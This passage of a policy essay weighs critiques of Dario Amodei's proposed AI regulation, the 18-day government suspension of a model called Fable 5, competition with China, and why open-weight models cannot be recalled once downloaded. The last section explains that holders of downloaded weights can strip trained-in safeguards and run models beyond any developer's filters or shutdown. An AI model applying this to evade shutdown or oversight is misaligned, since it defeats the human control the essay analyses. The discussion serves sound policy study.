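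Some critics consider the plan far too weak. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). A ban would remove the need to judge each model, but somebody would still have to decide which systems counted as superintelligent, and that decision would be subject to commercial pressure.

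### Arbitrary orders, China and incumbents

The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam argues that Amodei writes pages about keeping AI under control but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). The events of 2026 partly support this objection. One court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, and the Fable 5 order arrived on a Friday evening without details.

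But the government issued both orders without a law of the kind Amodei proposes. Refusing to pass one would leave officials free to use procurement and export law again. In its June statement, Anthropic distinguished such orders from a power it supported, which would block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A good statute could require written reasons, published tests and a quick appeal. It would protect companies only if it also limited the use of the older powers, because otherwise officials could choose whichever law had the fewest requirements.

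If officials wrongly suspend a harmless model for 18 days, the developer loses sales and customers lose a tool, but both can recover, whereas the damage from wrongly leaving a dangerous model running may be permanent. This favours letting officials act quickly on incomplete evidence, as long as the developer can appeal quickly and the order expires unless officials justify it within a fixed time. Repeated short orders could still ruin a small company, so the law would have to limit renewals.

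Critics of the Fable 5 suspension said that American restrictions give Chinese developers time to catch up, NDTV Profit reports. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. The suspension's eighteen days are between 5% and 10% of such a lead, and the real effect was smaller because the order stopped customers from using two models but did not stop Anthropic's research. A long ban on training would matter much more. Amodei answers that the lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as tighter chip controls. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei about China all year, according to Parekh. Nvidia would lose sales under tighter controls, so both men have commercial interests in the outcome.

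Critics also suspect that strict rules would protect the leading companies. Hot Air argues that the outside evaluators would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Such conflicts are a real risk in a small field, but a law could bar evaluators from taking money from the companies they test, or give the work to a public agency. Ojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, accepts that such rules could favour big laboratories, but finds it strange to let the developer alone decide whether to release a model that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The June plan would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also meet a size threshold, such as $500 million in AI revenue (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

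### Model files that anyone can download

All these powers work best on models that customers reach over the internet. Anthropic or one of its partners runs the computers that receive requests to Claude, and can refuse to answer them. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 on the evening it received the order because customers had never had copies of the model.

The developer of an open-weight model, such as the Qwen3.5 that Styles and Miller tested, publishes the file of numbers that makes up the model. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer. An order to the developer can stop new downloads from its website and prevent improved versions, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and the developer may not know who has them.

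Governments could also order websites to remove the file and cloud companies to stop running it. This would reduce use of the largest models, since few people own the hardware to run them and most customers pay a hosting company. SB 1047's rule for computing clusters would have helped with this. But a government can give orders only to companies within its jurisdiction, so hosts in other countries could keep running the model. People can also rename the file, compress it or train it further, which makes it harder for hosts to recognise.

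If 10,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and the authorities get 99% of them to delete it, a hundred copies remain, and any of their owners can pass the model on to 10,000 more people. Those who keep it are also likely to include the people most determined to misuse it. They can remove the safeguards trained into the model, and the download doesn't include the filters that a company like OpenAI runs on its own computers.

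A developer or regulator therefore has to judge whether an open-weight model is safe to release before it is published. If a fault is discovered later, only better defences can reduce the harm, such as the stronger hospital security and DNA screening that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. The same is true of a closed model once a thief has copied its files, so preventing theft also preserves the ability to shut a model down.
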